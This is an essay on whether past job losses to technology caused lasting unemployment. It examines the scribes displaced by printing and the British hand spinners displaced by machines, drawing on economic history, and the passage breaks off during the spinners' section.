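# Scribes, Luddites, canal boatmen and lamplighters: what past job losses to technology show about lasting unemployment

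## What lasting technological unemployment means and how history can test for it

Technological unemployment occurs when people lose work to a new technology and cannot find comparable work. The worry is much older than the term. In his *Treatise on Political Economy*, first published in 1803, the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say admitted that machines could deprive workers of their living, but called this a "transient evil" that cheaper goods would outweigh. The English economist David Ricardo said publicly in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but changed his mind in print in 1821. The phrase "technological unemployment" appeared in 1928 in a magazine article by the American economist Sumner Slichter, who thought the problem would be permanent. John Maynard Keynes made the phrase famous in 1930, but expected the problem to pass. In *What is Technological Unemployment?*,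 Küsters and Schneider (2025) trace the debate from Aristotle to the present and find it no closer to an agreed definition.

People who argue about lasting technological unemployment tend to cite the same few trades. Scribes copied books by hand until printing spread in the 15th century. The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816 in the name of the fictional Ned Ludd. Lamplighters, who tended street lamps before electric light, now come up in arguments about AI.

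One side argues that these trades show fear of machines is always mistaken. In its account of the Luddites, FEE, an American free-market foundation, says that rioters smashed power looms in Stockport in 1812, that their protest was "in vain", and that Britain went on to mass prosperity. According to Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, most popular books and policy reports on automation take a milder version of this view. When they mention history at all, they say that technology brings some disruption and then more jobs.

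The other side replies that the fears were sometimes right. MIT Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026) summarises research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who use the weavers of early industrial Britain to argue that higher productivity does not automatically benefit workers. In *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, the economic historian Benjamin Schneider calls the optimistic view "misleading", mainly because of the hand spinners, who far outnumbered the Luddites but are missing from the usual list. Schneider is an author of three of the works cited in these paragraphs, so this side has fewer independent sources than it might seem to.

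### Four questions inside one word

Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "unemployment". Küsters and Schneider read all 153 articles that use the phrase "technological unemployment" in twelve leading economics journals, and found that most define it briefly and loosely, if at all. Some economists mean a rise in the national unemployment rate, while others mean job losses in one occupation. So evidence that a machine put the members of a trade out of work can count as proof for one reader and be irrelevant to another.

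It helps to split the word into four questions:

1. Did the occupation shrink?
2. Did incumbents, the people already working in it when the technology arrived, lose work or pay?
3. Did entrants, the young people who would have joined it had it not shrunk, find other work?
4. Did unemployment or wages change across the whole economy?

A shrinking occupation is evidence of displacement, which means that a machine or new method has replaced workers in a task or occupation, whatever happens to those workers afterwards. An occupation can shrink without anyone losing a job. *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) describes the historian Hillary Vipond's research on English bootmaking, where most of the craft jobs disappeared. Existing bootmakers rarely lost their jobs, because the trade shrank mainly as young men stopped entering it.

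Workers can also lose pay or hours without leaving their trade. A weaver who keeps his loom but earns half as much for each piece of cloth still counts as a weaver in any tally of the trade. A weaver who has two days' work a week but wants six, which economists call underemployment, is counted too. The definition therefore needs the word "comparable". The *Oxford Dictionary of Economics*, which Küsters and Schneider quote, likewise allows for technological unemployment among workers with old skills when the new jobs are of a lower grade or need skills they lack.

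Harm to entrants is the hardest to see because people who are never hired don't appear among those dismissed. New jobs may well appear, but Schneider and Vipond find that sex, age, education and place affected who could get them.

Schneider and Vipond accept that, across the whole economy, new jobs have outnumbered lost ones over the past two centuries. That is a strong point for the optimists, but it leaves the other three questions open. Suppose a trade of 20,000 people vanishes overnight in a country with ten million workers. If none of them ever works again, the unemployment rate rises by 0.2 percentage points, and even that rise disappears once they stop looking for work, because the standard international definition of unemployment counts only people who are seeking it.

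"Lasting" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the economy permanently needs less labour, or that particular people never recover. A man of 45 who spends fifteen years without proper work has been unemployed for the rest of his working life, though those years may be only a small bump on a chart of the century. The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter thought technological unemployment was in general "ephemeral", but he conceded that what looks temporary in the statistics is often permanent for the worker.

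### How a machine that saves labour can add jobs

Suppose 100 workers make 100 pairs of gloves a day, which sell for £10 a pair. A machine then halves the labour each pair takes. If the trade still sells 100 pairs, it needs only 50 workers. But if labour is the only cost, wages stay the same, and competition forces the makers to pass on the whole saving, the price drops to £5 and people buy more gloves. The number of jobs then depends on how many more pairs they buy.

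| Pairs sold per day at £5 | Workers needed |
|---|---|
| 140 | 70 |
| 200 | 100 |
| 300 | 150 |

Sales have to double for employment to stay the same, and employment rises if they more than double. Economists call demand "elastic" when it grows more than proportionally as the price falls.

*AI and Jobs* (Bessen, 2018) gives the general rule. If *A* is output per worker and *D*(*p*) is the quantity people buy at price *p*, employment is *L* = *D*(*p*)/*A*. In a competitive market, the price falls in proportion to the rise in *A*. A 1% rise in output per worker then changes employment by about (ε − 1)%, where ε, the price elasticity of demand, is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Employment therefore grows when ε is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1.

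The American cotton industry first added jobs as its machines improved, then lost them. Output per worker rose nearly 30-fold during the 19th century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, so the mills took on more workers. Bessen estimates that the elasticity of demand was 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995. His explanation is that people will pay a lot for a first set of clothes, buy curtains only once cloth is cheap, and eventually have about as much cloth as they want. After that, better machines mostly cut jobs. The American industry that wove cotton and synthetic cloth had over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though foreign competition accounts for part of that fall.

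The glove example makes favourable assumptions about the machine's effect on jobs. In 1940 the economist Hans Staehle set out what that effect depends on: how much labour the device saves, how far that lowers costs, how far lower costs lower the price, and how strongly buyers respond. Any of these links can be weak. If leather makes up half the cost of a pair, halving the labour lowers the price only to £7.50, and a price cut of a quarter has to double sales to keep 100 people at work. If the makers keep the saving instead, the price stays at £10 and 50 workers lose their jobs.

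Bessen also assumes that machines help workers produce more rather than replacing them outright. When a machine does the whole task, extra sales create no extra work in that task. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI workers compete with people for posts. In the simulation, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points at an elasticity of 1.5, which should create jobs under Bessen's rule. The rise shrinks to 0.7 points at an elasticity of 4 and to 0.3 at 8. These are simulated results rather than historical evidence, but they are a reason not to treat an elasticity of 1 as a firm threshold for job growth.

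Growth in a trade's employment also doesn't show what happened to the people who already worked in it. The 150 glove workers in the last row of the table may be young people tending machines in another town, rather than the original workers.

### The lump of labour fallacy

People who worry that machines will take jobs are often warned about the "lump of labour" fallacy. The St. Louis Fed's *Examining the “Lump of Labor” Fallacy Using a Simple Economic Model* (2020) defines this as the assumption that there is a fixed amount of work to be done, so that any work a machine does is lost to people. The glove trade shows why this assumption is wrong. Cheaper gloves can create more glove-making, and buyers can spend what they save on something else that people make.

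The phrase "lump o' labour" was in print by 1843, in a novel by John Mills. But Angry Bear's *As Common as Ditchwater* credits David Schloss with inventing the mock "theory of the Lump of Labour" in an 1891 article on why working men disliked piece work, which paid them by the item rather than by the hour. Paul Samuelson's *Economics*, for decades a standard textbook, included a warning against the fallacy from its second edition on. More recently, *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI companies, calls the panic about AI the same old fallacy "with updated branding", on the grounds that human wants are not fixed.

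Wants may well be unlimited, but new work may still not arrive soon enough, near enough or at a decent wage for the people who lost the old work. Exposing the fallacy refutes one bad argument that technological unemployment happens, but it is not evidence that it doesn't.

Many people accused of assuming that there is a fixed amount of work did not need that assumption. A glove-maker who expects a machine to take his job is predicting what will happen in his own trade, and he may be right. Ricardo changed his mind about machinery for a different reason. In the chapter he added to his *Principles* in 1821, he argued that money an employer spends on building a machine is no longer available for wages, so the employer's profit can rise while the fund that supports workers shrinks, at least for a time. He still opposed discouraging machinery, because he expected that doing so would drive capital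 abroad. In 1988, Samuelson published a paper titled "Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery".

Walker (2007), in *Why economists dislike a lump of labor*, goes further and doubts that the fallacy is authentic. He finds the explanations of it inconsistent and notes that writers often use it to disparage proposals for shorter working hours. That may be too harsh, since some people do reason as if the amount of work were fixed. But accusing a particular group of the fallacy requires evidence of what its members believed, which writers seldom provide.

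### The attrition test

Often the only evidence about a vanished trade is a pair of headcounts some years apart. These can be compared with the decline that attrition alone would cause. Attrition shrinks an occupation without dismissals, because workers who retire or die are not all replaced. If careers last 40 years and ages are evenly spread, one worker in 40 reaches the end of a career each year. An occupation that stops recruiting therefore loses 2.5% of its starting workforce a year, or about 25% in ten years and half in twenty.

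A faster fall means that workers left early or employers dismissed them. The test does not show which. Leaving early is not always a misfortune, because some workers quit a declining trade for jobs in a better one.

A slower fall could happen without dismissals, but it does not prove there were none. If a trade shrinks from 100 workers to 80 in ten years, 25 may have retired and 5 joined. Alternatively, 25 may have retired while employers dismissed another 15 and hired 20 younger workers at lower wages. The headcounts would be the same in both cases, and also if everyone who stayed had taken a large pay cut.

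The 25% figure is a rough guide, because few trades have evenly spread ages. If a trade has grown quickly by hiring young people, hardly anyone in it is close to retirement, and a fall of even 10% in a decade may mean that people were pushed out. A trade that has been declining for years is full of older workers and can shrink by more than 25% in a decade without any dismissals. Career length matters even more. With 30-year careers the figure is 33%, and a job that people usually hold for five years can lose all its workers in five years without dismissals.

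Still, the arithmetic explains why speed comes up so often in this literature. Vipond told the newsletter Platypus Economics that pace mattered in bootmaking because the change was slow enough for older workers to finish their careers. Hiring matters even when a trade shrinks quickly. In the *Displacement Is Endogenous* simulation, at the elasticity of 1.5, reduced hiring accounts for about 60% of the jobs that people lose.

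### What records survive

Early industrial Britain had no national unemployment statistics. In *Technological Unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2020), Vipond answered "We don't know" to the question of whether technological unemployment had swept England after the Industrial Revolution.

The lack of national unemployment figures has shaped what historians concluded. In the long dispute over whether industrialisation raised British living standards, Max Hartwell, who argued that it did, conceded "pockets of underemployment" after the Marxist historian Eric Hobsbawm pressed the point, but then played them down. Recent indices of living standards omit unemployment because there are no national figures for it, which makes it easy to assume that there was little unemployment.

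From 1841 the census recorded individuals' occupations every ten years. Researchers now have digital versions of the returns from 1851 to 1911, with over 170 million individual records, and can sometimes follow the same person from one census to the next. They can therefore study what happened to people already working in a trade, which totals alone cannot show. The Economic History Society's *Granular Occupational Data in 19th Century Britain* points out that totals can also mislead, because the figures for bootmaking as a whole hide a collapse in the number of "binders", who sewed the upper part of the boot by hand. Job titles also don't show hours or earnings. This limits the record of women's work most, because many women combined several kinds of paid work over a year and had no single occupation to report.

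Before 1841 the evidence is thinner and was rarely collected for counting. Workers' petitions describe lost work and falling pay in detail, but the workers wanted something from Parliament and had reason to describe the worst. Guild records list members and leave out everyone who worked outside the guild. Parish replies to official inquiries, which Schneider uses for the hand spinners, report whether a place had work but not how many people there went without it. It is also hard to tell from any of these sources whether a machine caused the losses, since a war, a bad harvest or a change of fashion could put just as many people out of work. Much of the evidence for book copying, the oldest of the trades, is the books themselves. Historians can date and count them, but a manuscript shows only that somebody was still copying when it was made, not what other copyists were doing.

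## Scribes after the printing press, 1450 to 1600

Around 1450, the people who copied books in Europe included monks, nuns, students, university copyists, notaries, and commercial scribes. Only some of them made their living from copying. A monk who stopped would still be fed, so the number of handwritten books is a poor guide to how many livelihoods printing threatened.

Until the 12th century, the Church did most book copying. As towns and universities grew, lay workshops took over much of the trade. Rasmussen (1962), in *The Transition from Manuscript to Printed Book*, describes the trade in Paris, where the university supervised the stationers, who employed scribes in their own workshops. A board of stationers and professors checked the texts for accuracy. The stationers divided a reliable master copy into sections, each called a *pecia*, and hired the sections out separately so that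 many people could copy one book at once. Because every section had a known length, stationer and scribe could agree on the pay before the work began.

Other scribes had to find their own customers. Smarthistory, an art history website, describes an advertisement that Herman Strepel, a professional scribe in Münster, made in about 1447. He wrote out samples of his scripts and added their names in gold. A Paris scribe called Herneis wrote on the last page of a client's book that readers could find him across from Notre-Dame.

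Many copyists were readers who needed a book. Scholars have listed about 250 handwritten 15th-century copies of one Latin-German dictionary, and a good number of the copyists noted that they were students. The book historian Paul Needham suggests, in a passage reprinted in History of Information's *From About 1440 -1470 the Production of Manuscript Books Increased*, that copying the dictionary was a common task in German schools. When a printed dictionary replaced a student's handwritten copy, it saved the student work without taking paid work from anyone.

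### Labour, prices and output

A scribe had to repeat all the work for each copy of a book. In a printing shop, much of the work came before the first copy, and printing created new trades to do it. Type-founders cast the letters in metal, compositors set them into pages, and correctors read the pages for mistakes. Pressmen then inked the type and pulled the press for each sheet. Correctors appeared early. Giuliani's *Notizie sulla tipografia ligure sino a tutto il secolo XVI* reprints a notice from an edition of Cicero's letters that Filippo da Lavagna published in Milan in 1472. Lavagna says he had 300 copies made and that a scholar read and corrected every page before it went to press.

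The humanist Benedetto Brugnoli, who lived through the arrival of printing, said that twenty men could now print more books in a month than a hundred could once have copied in a year. The historian Alexander Lee quotes the remark in *The war against printing*, published in Engelsberg Ideas. By Brugnoli's figures, 20 months of labour in a printing shop produced more books than 1,200 months of copying, so a printed book took at most one-sixtieth of the labour of a copied one.

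Brugnoli was praising printing rather than reporting measured output, and the real ratio varied with edition size. An hour of typesetting adds 12 seconds of labour to each copy in an edition of 300 and two minutes to each copy in an edition of 30.

Dittmar (2019) reports in *The Economic Origins of Modern Science* that writing labour typically made up two-thirds of the cost of a manuscript. Suppose a manuscript cost 90 days' wages, 60 of them for the writing. If printing cut those 60 days to one and nothing else changed, the book would cost 31 days' wages.

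Book prices kept falling for more than a century. Dittmar collected over 1,600 prices of printed books from 1460 to 1625, half of them from Hernando Colón, the son of Christopher Columbus, who recorded what he paid for each book and where. In the 1460s, 200 pages cost close to 100 days of an unskilled labourer's wages. By 1600 they cost less than one day's wages. About a third of the fall came from changes in the books, such as smaller formats. For books of the same kind, the price still fell by about 1.7% a year, or roughly 90% over 140 years.

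Cheaper books sold in large numbers. Rasmussen estimates that more than 14.5 million were printed by 1500, multiplying some 37,000 known editions by an average run of 400 copies. Even so, if printing a book took a sixtieth of the labour of copying one, sales would have had to rise sixtyfold for printing shops to employ as many people as copying had.

Printing probably didn't provide as much work as copying had, at least before 1500. Printers produced 14.5 million books over 50 years, or 290,000 a year. At Brugnoli's ratio of about 60 to one, that took as much labour as copying about 4,800 manuscripts a year. MetaFilter's *Female Scribes in the Middle Ages* (2025) quotes researchers' estimate that women copied more than 110,000 medieval manuscripts, at least 1.1% of the total, which implies a total of about 10 million. That averages 10,000 manuscripts a year over a thousand years, and the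 15th century was a busy time for copyists. These figures are rough. If the true saving was ten to one, the printers' labour equalled that of copying 29,000 manuscripts a year, and printing could have provided more work than copying. The calculation also leaves out papermakers, binders and booksellers, who had more to do as the number of books grew.

### A boom and then a collapse

The best evidence on the pace of change comes from manuscripts in which the scribe wrote the date. Needham gives totals for about 10,400 of them from the 15th century, of which these are a selection:

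| Years | Dated manuscripts |
|---|---|
| 1426–30 | 361 |
| 1446–50 | 688 |
| 1466–70 | 1,035 |
| 1471–75 | 800 |
| 1476–80 | 531 |
| 1486–90 | 309 |

Copying was booming when printing arrived and continued to boom for most of the press's first two decades. One reason was paper, which the French national library's *Medieval Book Production* describes as lighter, cheaper and quicker to make than parchment. Copying began to decline when printing spread beyond a few towns. Printers across Europe had issued about 325 to 350 surviving editions by the end of 1469, followed by over 400 more in the next two years and nearly 800 in the two after that.

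Historians used to put the turning point later. According to Schmitz's *Oltre Benjamin*, a survey of early distrust of printing, Tilo Brandis dated print's victory over manuscript to around the 1480s. Uwe Neddermeyer's later, more quantitative work dates the start of the manuscript's crisis to 1470–71 and puts the copying workshops in second place only two years after that.

The number of dated manuscripts fell by 49% in ten years and by 70% in twenty, much faster than the 25% and 50% expected from attrition alone. Actual attrition among copyists was probably even slower than those figures assume, because the trade had nearly tripled its output in 40 years and would have taken on many young people. Someone who began copying at 20 in 1455 was about 35 when the decline started and about 55 when it reached 70%.

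But Needham counted books, and the attrition test is about people. Part of the drop must come from students and priests who bought a printed text instead of copying one out. A professional who lost book work could also turn to letters and contracts, which don't appear in a catalogue of manuscripts. The figures are strong evidence that printing displaced the copying of books, but they can't show how many copyists ended up without a living.

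### What the copyists did next

No source counts unemployed scribes. There are a few careers, a few complaints, and plenty of signs that people still paid for handwriting.

Printing is cheap only in quantity, so anything that people needed in one or two copies was still written by hand. This included the contracts of the first printers in Genoa. Staglieno, in *Sui primordi dell'arte della stampa in Genova*, found the deed of February 1471 in which Lambert of Delft and Antonio Mathia of Antwerp formed a partnership with three local lawyers to set up a press. A notary, Lorenzo de Costa, wrote it by hand, as notaries did the records of the later loans, sales and quarrels. Courts, tax offices and merchants still needed clerks long after 1600.

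Scribes could also find work teaching. In 1470 a priest called Clement of Padua asked the government of Lucca for money to start a press, and it offered him two florins a month if he also gave public writing lessons. More people could now afford books, and some of them wanted to learn to write as well.

Some rich buyers went on preferring manuscripts. Duke Federico da Montefeltro of Urbino was famous for this, although Schmitz points out that he owned printed books too. Scribes also made luxury copies of books that were already in print. In 1477 William Caxton printed *The Dictes or Sayengis of the Philosophers* in Westminster, and a scribe then copied it by hand as a presentation volume for King Edward IV. Such work supported excellent calligraphers, but it didn't help scribes who had earned a living copying plain school grammars.

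For a time, the press brought work to illuminators, who painted the pictures and initials in manuscripts, because early printers left spaces for decoration and hired them to fill these. But according to an account that History of Information reproduces, the illuminators were fighting "a losing battle", and by 1500–1520 printed books of hours were replacing painted ones.

Some scribes became printers. The move may have seemed natural because people at the time thought of a printed book as a manuscript made by "a new method of artificial writing", according to the publisher's summary of Bühler's *The Fifteenth Century Book*. The Cretan scribe Zacharias Callierges gave up copying to print, but was able to return to copying when his press failed.

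Most copyists had a harder time entering the printing trade. Rasmussen says that the first printers belonged to the goldsmiths' guild, which makes sense because printing depended on casting metal, and in Italy many of the early printers were Germans. Printers also guarded their knowledge. When Lambert of Delft sold his half of the Genoa press in 1472, he promised never to print again or teach anyone to print, anywhere in the world. Two days later his former partner signed a contract to teach the craft to the new investor's brother and share its secrets with no one else.

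Printing was also an insecure job. Printers had to pay for type, paper and wages before selling a single copy, and too many of them chose the same Latin classics. A glut in 1472–73 ruined many firms. Lee reports that about a hundred printing houses operated in Venice up to 1490, but only 23 of them were active in the following decade and ten survived to the end of the century.

### The complaints

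The Genoese copyists' petition of May 1472 is the clearest protest by a group of scribes. Giuliani prints the Latin text. The copyists said that recently arrived foreigners were destroying their craft with printed books, and that the craft supported its masters and countless citizens who copied in private because they were poor. They complained that the foreigners paid no local taxes and would take their money and leave, as they had done elsewhere. They also feared that nobody would bother to learn good handwriting any more.

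The copyists asked for a compromise. They wanted to keep a short list of books for themselves, including breviaries, missals, psalters, elementary Latin grammars and Aesop, and were willing to leave the printers everything else. Staglieno showed that bibliographers had long been wrong to believe that the copyists demanded a ban on printing and got the printers expelled. The copyists described the titles they wanted as few and of little value, but schools and churches bought these books again and again, which made them the best suited to large editions. Some 300 editions of Donatus, one of the grammars on the list, are known today.

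In the same petition, the copyists asked the city to stop priests and members of their own trade from copying the listed books onto poor sheepskin, on which the writing barely lasted two years. Cheap handwritten books were evidently hurting them as well.

On 11 May the city's rulers passed the petition to the officials who reviewed guild rules. Staglieno could not establish whether the government ever granted it, but Schmitz describes it as rejected. The printers had three powerful backers, all among the leading lawyers in Genoa. The first press closed because of a plague and a series of disputes in which one partner twice had the other arrested. In October 1474 the press, type and tools were sold for seven ducats.

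Genoa later went more than 30 years without a printer, but this gave its copyists little protection because printed books came in from elsewhere. Bartolomeo Lupoto was a Genoese bookseller whose workshop specialised in the kinds of manuscript that the petition was meant to protect. History of Information's *Scribes in Genoa Attempt to Block Competition from Printers* describes how he adapted by selling printed books with hand decoration, and in 1487 his shop was full of books from Venice. Unlike the poor citizens who copied at home, he had a shop and customers.

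Filippo de Strata, a friar and scribe on the Venetian island of Murano, complained about printing in a Latin poem addressed to Doge Nicolò Marcello, the head of the Venetian state, in 1473 or 1474. History of Information's *Scribe Filippo de Strata's Polemic Against Printing* gives the poem in English. De Strata says that printers have driven respectable scribes, including him, from their homes, and that they sell their books for next to nothing "while a true writer dies of hunger". He also calls the pen a maiden and the press a harlot, and accuses printers of corrupting the young with Ovid, drinking too much and letting ignorant people pass themselves off as teachers.

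De Strata's poem expresses a real grievance about prices, but it is poor evidence that scribes went hungry. He came from a wealthy family, lived in a religious house, and sent the poem with a book he had written out himself, for which he hoped the Doge would reward him. About twenty years later he was still writing against printers.

The Doge did not act on de Strata's request to shut down the printing industry, which the Venetian government had earlier encouraged. In 1469 it granted Johannes of Speyer a five-year monopoly on printing. Primary Sources on Copyright reports that he died within months and the monopoly lapsed, after which rival printers quickly moved in.

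Antonio Sinibaldi of Florence is a better case, because he was a professional. He copied a book of hours for Lorenzo de' Medici, so he was near the top of his trade. In 1480 he told the tax authorities that he had less work than before and little to live on. Schmitz warns that he was exaggerating to get a tax reduction, but he must have thought the story was believable.

Johannes Trithemius, the Benedictine abbot of Sponheim in Germany, finished the best-known defence of scribes, *In Praise of Scribes*, in 1492. Benecchi, in *Edition, traduction et commentaire du De laude scriptorum de Jean Trithème*, calls it praise of copying by hand more than of scribes. Trithemius thought that a monk who wrote out a sacred text absorbed its meaning and earned an eternal reward, while printing was only manual work. He belonged to a movement to reform monasteries and was mainly addressing novices, for whom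 copying was a spiritual exercise. He did not argue about wages, and he willingly had the book printed in Mainz in 1494, so it is a mistake to cite him as a worker afraid for his job.

None of these protests involved breaking a press. That may be because so many copyists had no wages to lose, or because those who did were scattered among workshops and private homes. The petition and the poem don't show whether either explanation is right, and the absence of riots isn't evidence that nobody was hurt.

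### Did copyists keep the press out of Paris and Constantinople?

In a popular story, the scribes of Paris delayed printing for 20 years. Giuliani repeats a version in which 6,000 copyists held up the press until 1470, but gives no source. The number is suspicious because it would have been several per cent of the city's population.

The dates are a bigger problem for the claim of a 20-year delay in Paris. The claim counts from Gutenberg's first work in Mainz, around 1450, but printing took about as long to reach Italian cities. It reached Rome in 1467, Venice in 1469, and Florence, Milan and Bologna in 1471. Paris had its first press in 1470, in the Sorbonne, where Guillaume Fichet and Johann Heynlein had invited three printers to work. Both men were members of the university, which supervised the city's book trade. Individual copyists may well have objected, but printing did not arrive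 in Paris 20 years late.

The claim that scribes held back printing is harder to dismiss in the Ottoman Empire, where printing in Arabic script came late. Ibrahim Müteferrika opened the first Turkish press to print in Arabic letters only in the 1720s, and some writers blame the copyists of Constantinople for the delay. Yet Jewish printers were producing Hebrew books in the city by 1493, so nobody had kept out the press itself. Copyists may have helped to hold back printing in Arabic script, along with religious scholars who valued handwritten texts, the difficulty of casting joined letters, and a shortage of buyers. The delay alone doesn't show that copyists caused it, and they seem unlikely to have held off printing for two centuries by themselves.

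### Who gained

Printing also changed what other educated people earned. Dittmar used the payrolls of seven Italian universities, with 7,015 salaries in the main comparison, and measured them against the wages of skilled building workers. Before printing, the median professor earned about as much as a skilled craftsman. By the second quarter of the 16th century, the figure was twice as much. The same data include schoolteachers in Siena and bank clerks, whose work was closer to what a copyist could do:

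| Pay in years of skilled wages | 1450–74 | 1475–99 | 1500–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors (median) | 0.94 | 1.36 | 1.74 |
| Schoolteachers (mean) | 1.01 | 1.20 | 1.94 |
| Bank clerks (mean) | 0.70 | 0.90 | no data |

The clerks earned 0.96 in the last quarter of the 16th century, about the same as in the early 15th. A scribe who became a teacher may therefore have done well, while one who became a clerk probably saw no special benefit. The samples are small, with 222 teachers' salaries and 137 clerks' salaries over the whole period, and nobody has traced copyists into either job.

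It is also hard to be sure that printing raised the professors' pay. Dittmar argues that salaries were flat before printing, and that they began to rise too early for the Reformation or Columbus's voyage to be the cause. But the press reached the Italian university towns at nearly the same time, so there is no similar town without one to compare them with. The evidence is better for professors of scientific subjects such as medicine, mathematics and astronomy, whose pay rose about 25% relative to that of colleagues in other fields after 1475. This result holds when Dittmar compares professors at the same university in the same period. Printing had made it easier for science professors to spread their knowledge and build their reputations.

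These gains went to people who used books, mostly a small elite. Dittmar's *Information technology and economic change* reports that economists have struggled to find any effect of printing on income per head or productivity across whole countries. The loss of a few thousand copyists' incomes was a much smaller change, so it would not show up in national figures.

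## Hand spinners after the spinning machines, 1770 to 1834

Hand spinning employed so many people that its disappearance could have shown up in national unemployment figures, but Britain kept none at the time. Around 1770 about 700,000 people, or 8% of the British population, spun yarn by hand, according to Schneider's 2026 article in the history journal *Past & Present*. By the 1830s factory machines had replaced them. Schneider calls this the largest case of technological unemployment yet examined. Spinners broke machines a generation before the Luddites protested in the same industry.

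### Work at the wheel

A spinner drew out fibres of wool, cotton or flax with her fingers while a wheel twisted them into yarn. Making cloth took several times more spinners than weavers (Erickson, 2019, *Alice Clark 100 Reading Group*). Most weavers were men, but nearly all spinners were women and children. *When did spinsters spin?* (Erickson, 2025) traces the word "spinster" to a 14th-century name for a woman who spun. It later meant an unmarried woman, presumably because so many single women did the work. As late as 1801, a census listing near Warrington used it for wives and widows who spun.

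Spinning was rarely a full-time job. A dealer supplied the fibre and paid a piece rate for the yarn. In *Stranded Spinsters* (2018), Humphries and Schneider compare this arrangement to a zero-hours contract, because a spinner had work only when the dealer had fibre for her. Many women stopped spinning at harvest time and spun most in winter. Spinners lived all over Britain, often in farming villages where their husbands did not work in textiles.

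Historians disagree about how much hand spinners earned. Muldrew (2011), in *‘Th’ancient Distaff’ and ‘Whirling Spindle’*, finds that spinning could bring in over 30% of a poorer household's income. Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, think Muldrew's wage figures are too high, because several come from pamphlets whose writers were promoting one kind of cloth over another. They also checked a Tudor document that Muldrew cites for a rate of 3d a pound, and found that it gives 20d a stone, or about 1.4d a pound. Their own evidence, much of it from account books, points to low pay.

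The economic historian Robert Allen argues that British spinners were expensive enough to make inventing machines worthwhile. *Wages at the Wheel*, by Humphries and Schneider, reports Allen's reply to them that "a sturdy hardworking young spinner" could make about a pound of coarse yarn a day, enough to earn 8d. The dispute is mainly about why industrialisation began in Britain, but it also affects estimates of how much families lost when the work disappeared. Even if Muldrew's wage estimates were twice the true level, a household that seemed to get 30% of its income from spinning would still have got about 18%.

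### How many people spun

Nobody counted the spinners at the time. Historians estimate their number by dividing the amount of fibre Britain spun by the amount one person could spin, which depended heavily on the fineness of the yarn. In 1715 the wool merchant John Haynes wrote that a spinner spun about seven pounds of wool a week for traditional cloth, but slightly less than one pound for the finer new kinds. A 240-pound pack of wool therefore gave a week's work to 34 spinners if it was for traditional cloth, or to 250 if it was for the finer kinds.

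Working hours are an even bigger problem. In *Stranded Spinsters*, Humphries and Schneider calculate that Britain needed more than 500,000 spinners in 1750 if they all worked full time. If the average spinner worked half time, making the same amount of yarn took more than a million people.

That may explain part of the gap between the published figures. Muldrew estimates that probably over a million women and children were spinning by the mid-18th century. Erickson's 2019 piece gives Muldrew's estimate for later in the century as 1.5 million, or nearly 75% of all women over 14. Yet Schneider cites the same research for perhaps 10% of England's population in 1770, which would be about 650,000 people. These figures can't all measure the same thing. Schneider's 700,000 for the whole of Britain is cautious, but it could easily be wrong by a few hundred thousand. On any of these estimates, spinning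 was the largest manufacturing occupation in the country.

### The machines

Three inventions of the 1760s and 1770s changed spinning. The spinning jenny let one person spin several threads at once by hand, the water frame replaced muscle with water power, and the mule made finer yarn. By Schneider's figures, output per worker rose more than 100-fold between 1760 and 1830. Keeping every spinner in work would have required yarn sales to grow as much, but Humphries and Schneider describe the short-run growth in demand as limited.

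Hand spinners could not compete for long by accepting lower piece rates. *After the great inventions* (Maw, 2021) cites estimates that the real value added in cotton spinning, roughly the price of yarn minus the cost of the raw cotton in it, fell sharply between the late 1780s and the early 19th century, and again in the 1820s. A hand spinner's pay had to come out of that margin, which shrank as the machines improved.

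Erickson dates machine spinning from the 1740s in silk, always the smallest branch, and from the 1780s in cotton. Linen and wool followed later, so a woman who spun wool in Devon might have kept her work many years longer than a cotton spinner in Lancashire.

Even within wool, the effects varied from place to place. An older history, *The Industrial Revolution*, says that jennies in two Devon towns worried the spinners in 1791 but had not noticeably hurt their trade. At Pucklechurch in Gloucestershire, machines were already pushing out less skilled spinners. Those who remained had to make finer thread at the same rate per pound, which meant more work for the same money. *The Industrial Revolution* also reports that pay in the eastern counties had dropped to 4d a day, from 7d or 8d forty years before.

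*Observations . . . on the Loss of Woollen Spinning*, a pamphlet of about 1794 (reprinted in extract by Fordham University), says that the men and boys who combed wool might find other jobs. It says that labourers' wives in country parishes, however, had to work at home, so without spinning they had no work "except when they can go into the fields". The writer thought it "a mockery of misery" to tell a mother of small children to set them to work where there was no wool. The pamphlet is a plea on the spinners' behalf, but it gives a believable reason why they couldn't simply change jobs.

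Humphries and Schneider estimate that factory wages in the 1790s were about twice the hand spinner's average for the century. But the early mills stood beside fast rivers, often far from the villages that had lost spinning, and they offered few jobs for men. A family that moved to one for the wife's wage might lose the husband's. Mill owners had such trouble recruiting that many took orphans from the parish authorities as apprentices. Later mills used steam and could be built in towns, but by then men were running the spinning mules.

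In 1851 less than 1% of the British population worked in the factory jobs that the machines had created, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. The population had more than doubled since 1770, so these percentages exaggerate the fall in the number of workers. Still, 1% of 21 million is 210,000, so at most about 105,000 women and girls had such jobs, compared with the 700,000 people, nearly all women and children, who had once spun by hand.

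### The machine-breaking of the 1770s

Spinners and their families attacked the machines early on. In the best-known riots, in October 1779, crowds in Lancashire destroyed Richard Arkwright's water-powered mill at Birkacre and broke large jennies in the surrounding towns. They generally spared the small jennies that families could use at home. These also saved labour, so the crowds seem to have objected to the factory machines rather than to every new device.

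A booklet of 1780 proposed taxing the machines because they replaced workers. Schneider thinks this may be the first proposal for an automation tax. Parliament investigated the distress in Lancashire the same year. The government refused either to limit the machines or to support the people they had put out of work, partly because cheap yarn was raising the earnings of male weavers, according to *Gender Equality, Growth, and How a Technological Trap Destroyed Female Work* (Humphries and Schneider, 2021).

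### What the parishes reported

Schneider looked for descriptions of whether women in a particular place could find work, and the article draws on more than 200 sources. An earlier version, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), counts over 2,200 observations in them and finds that the effects on women and their households lasted from the 1780s to at least the mid-1830s. Most of the comparison over time comes from three large surveys.

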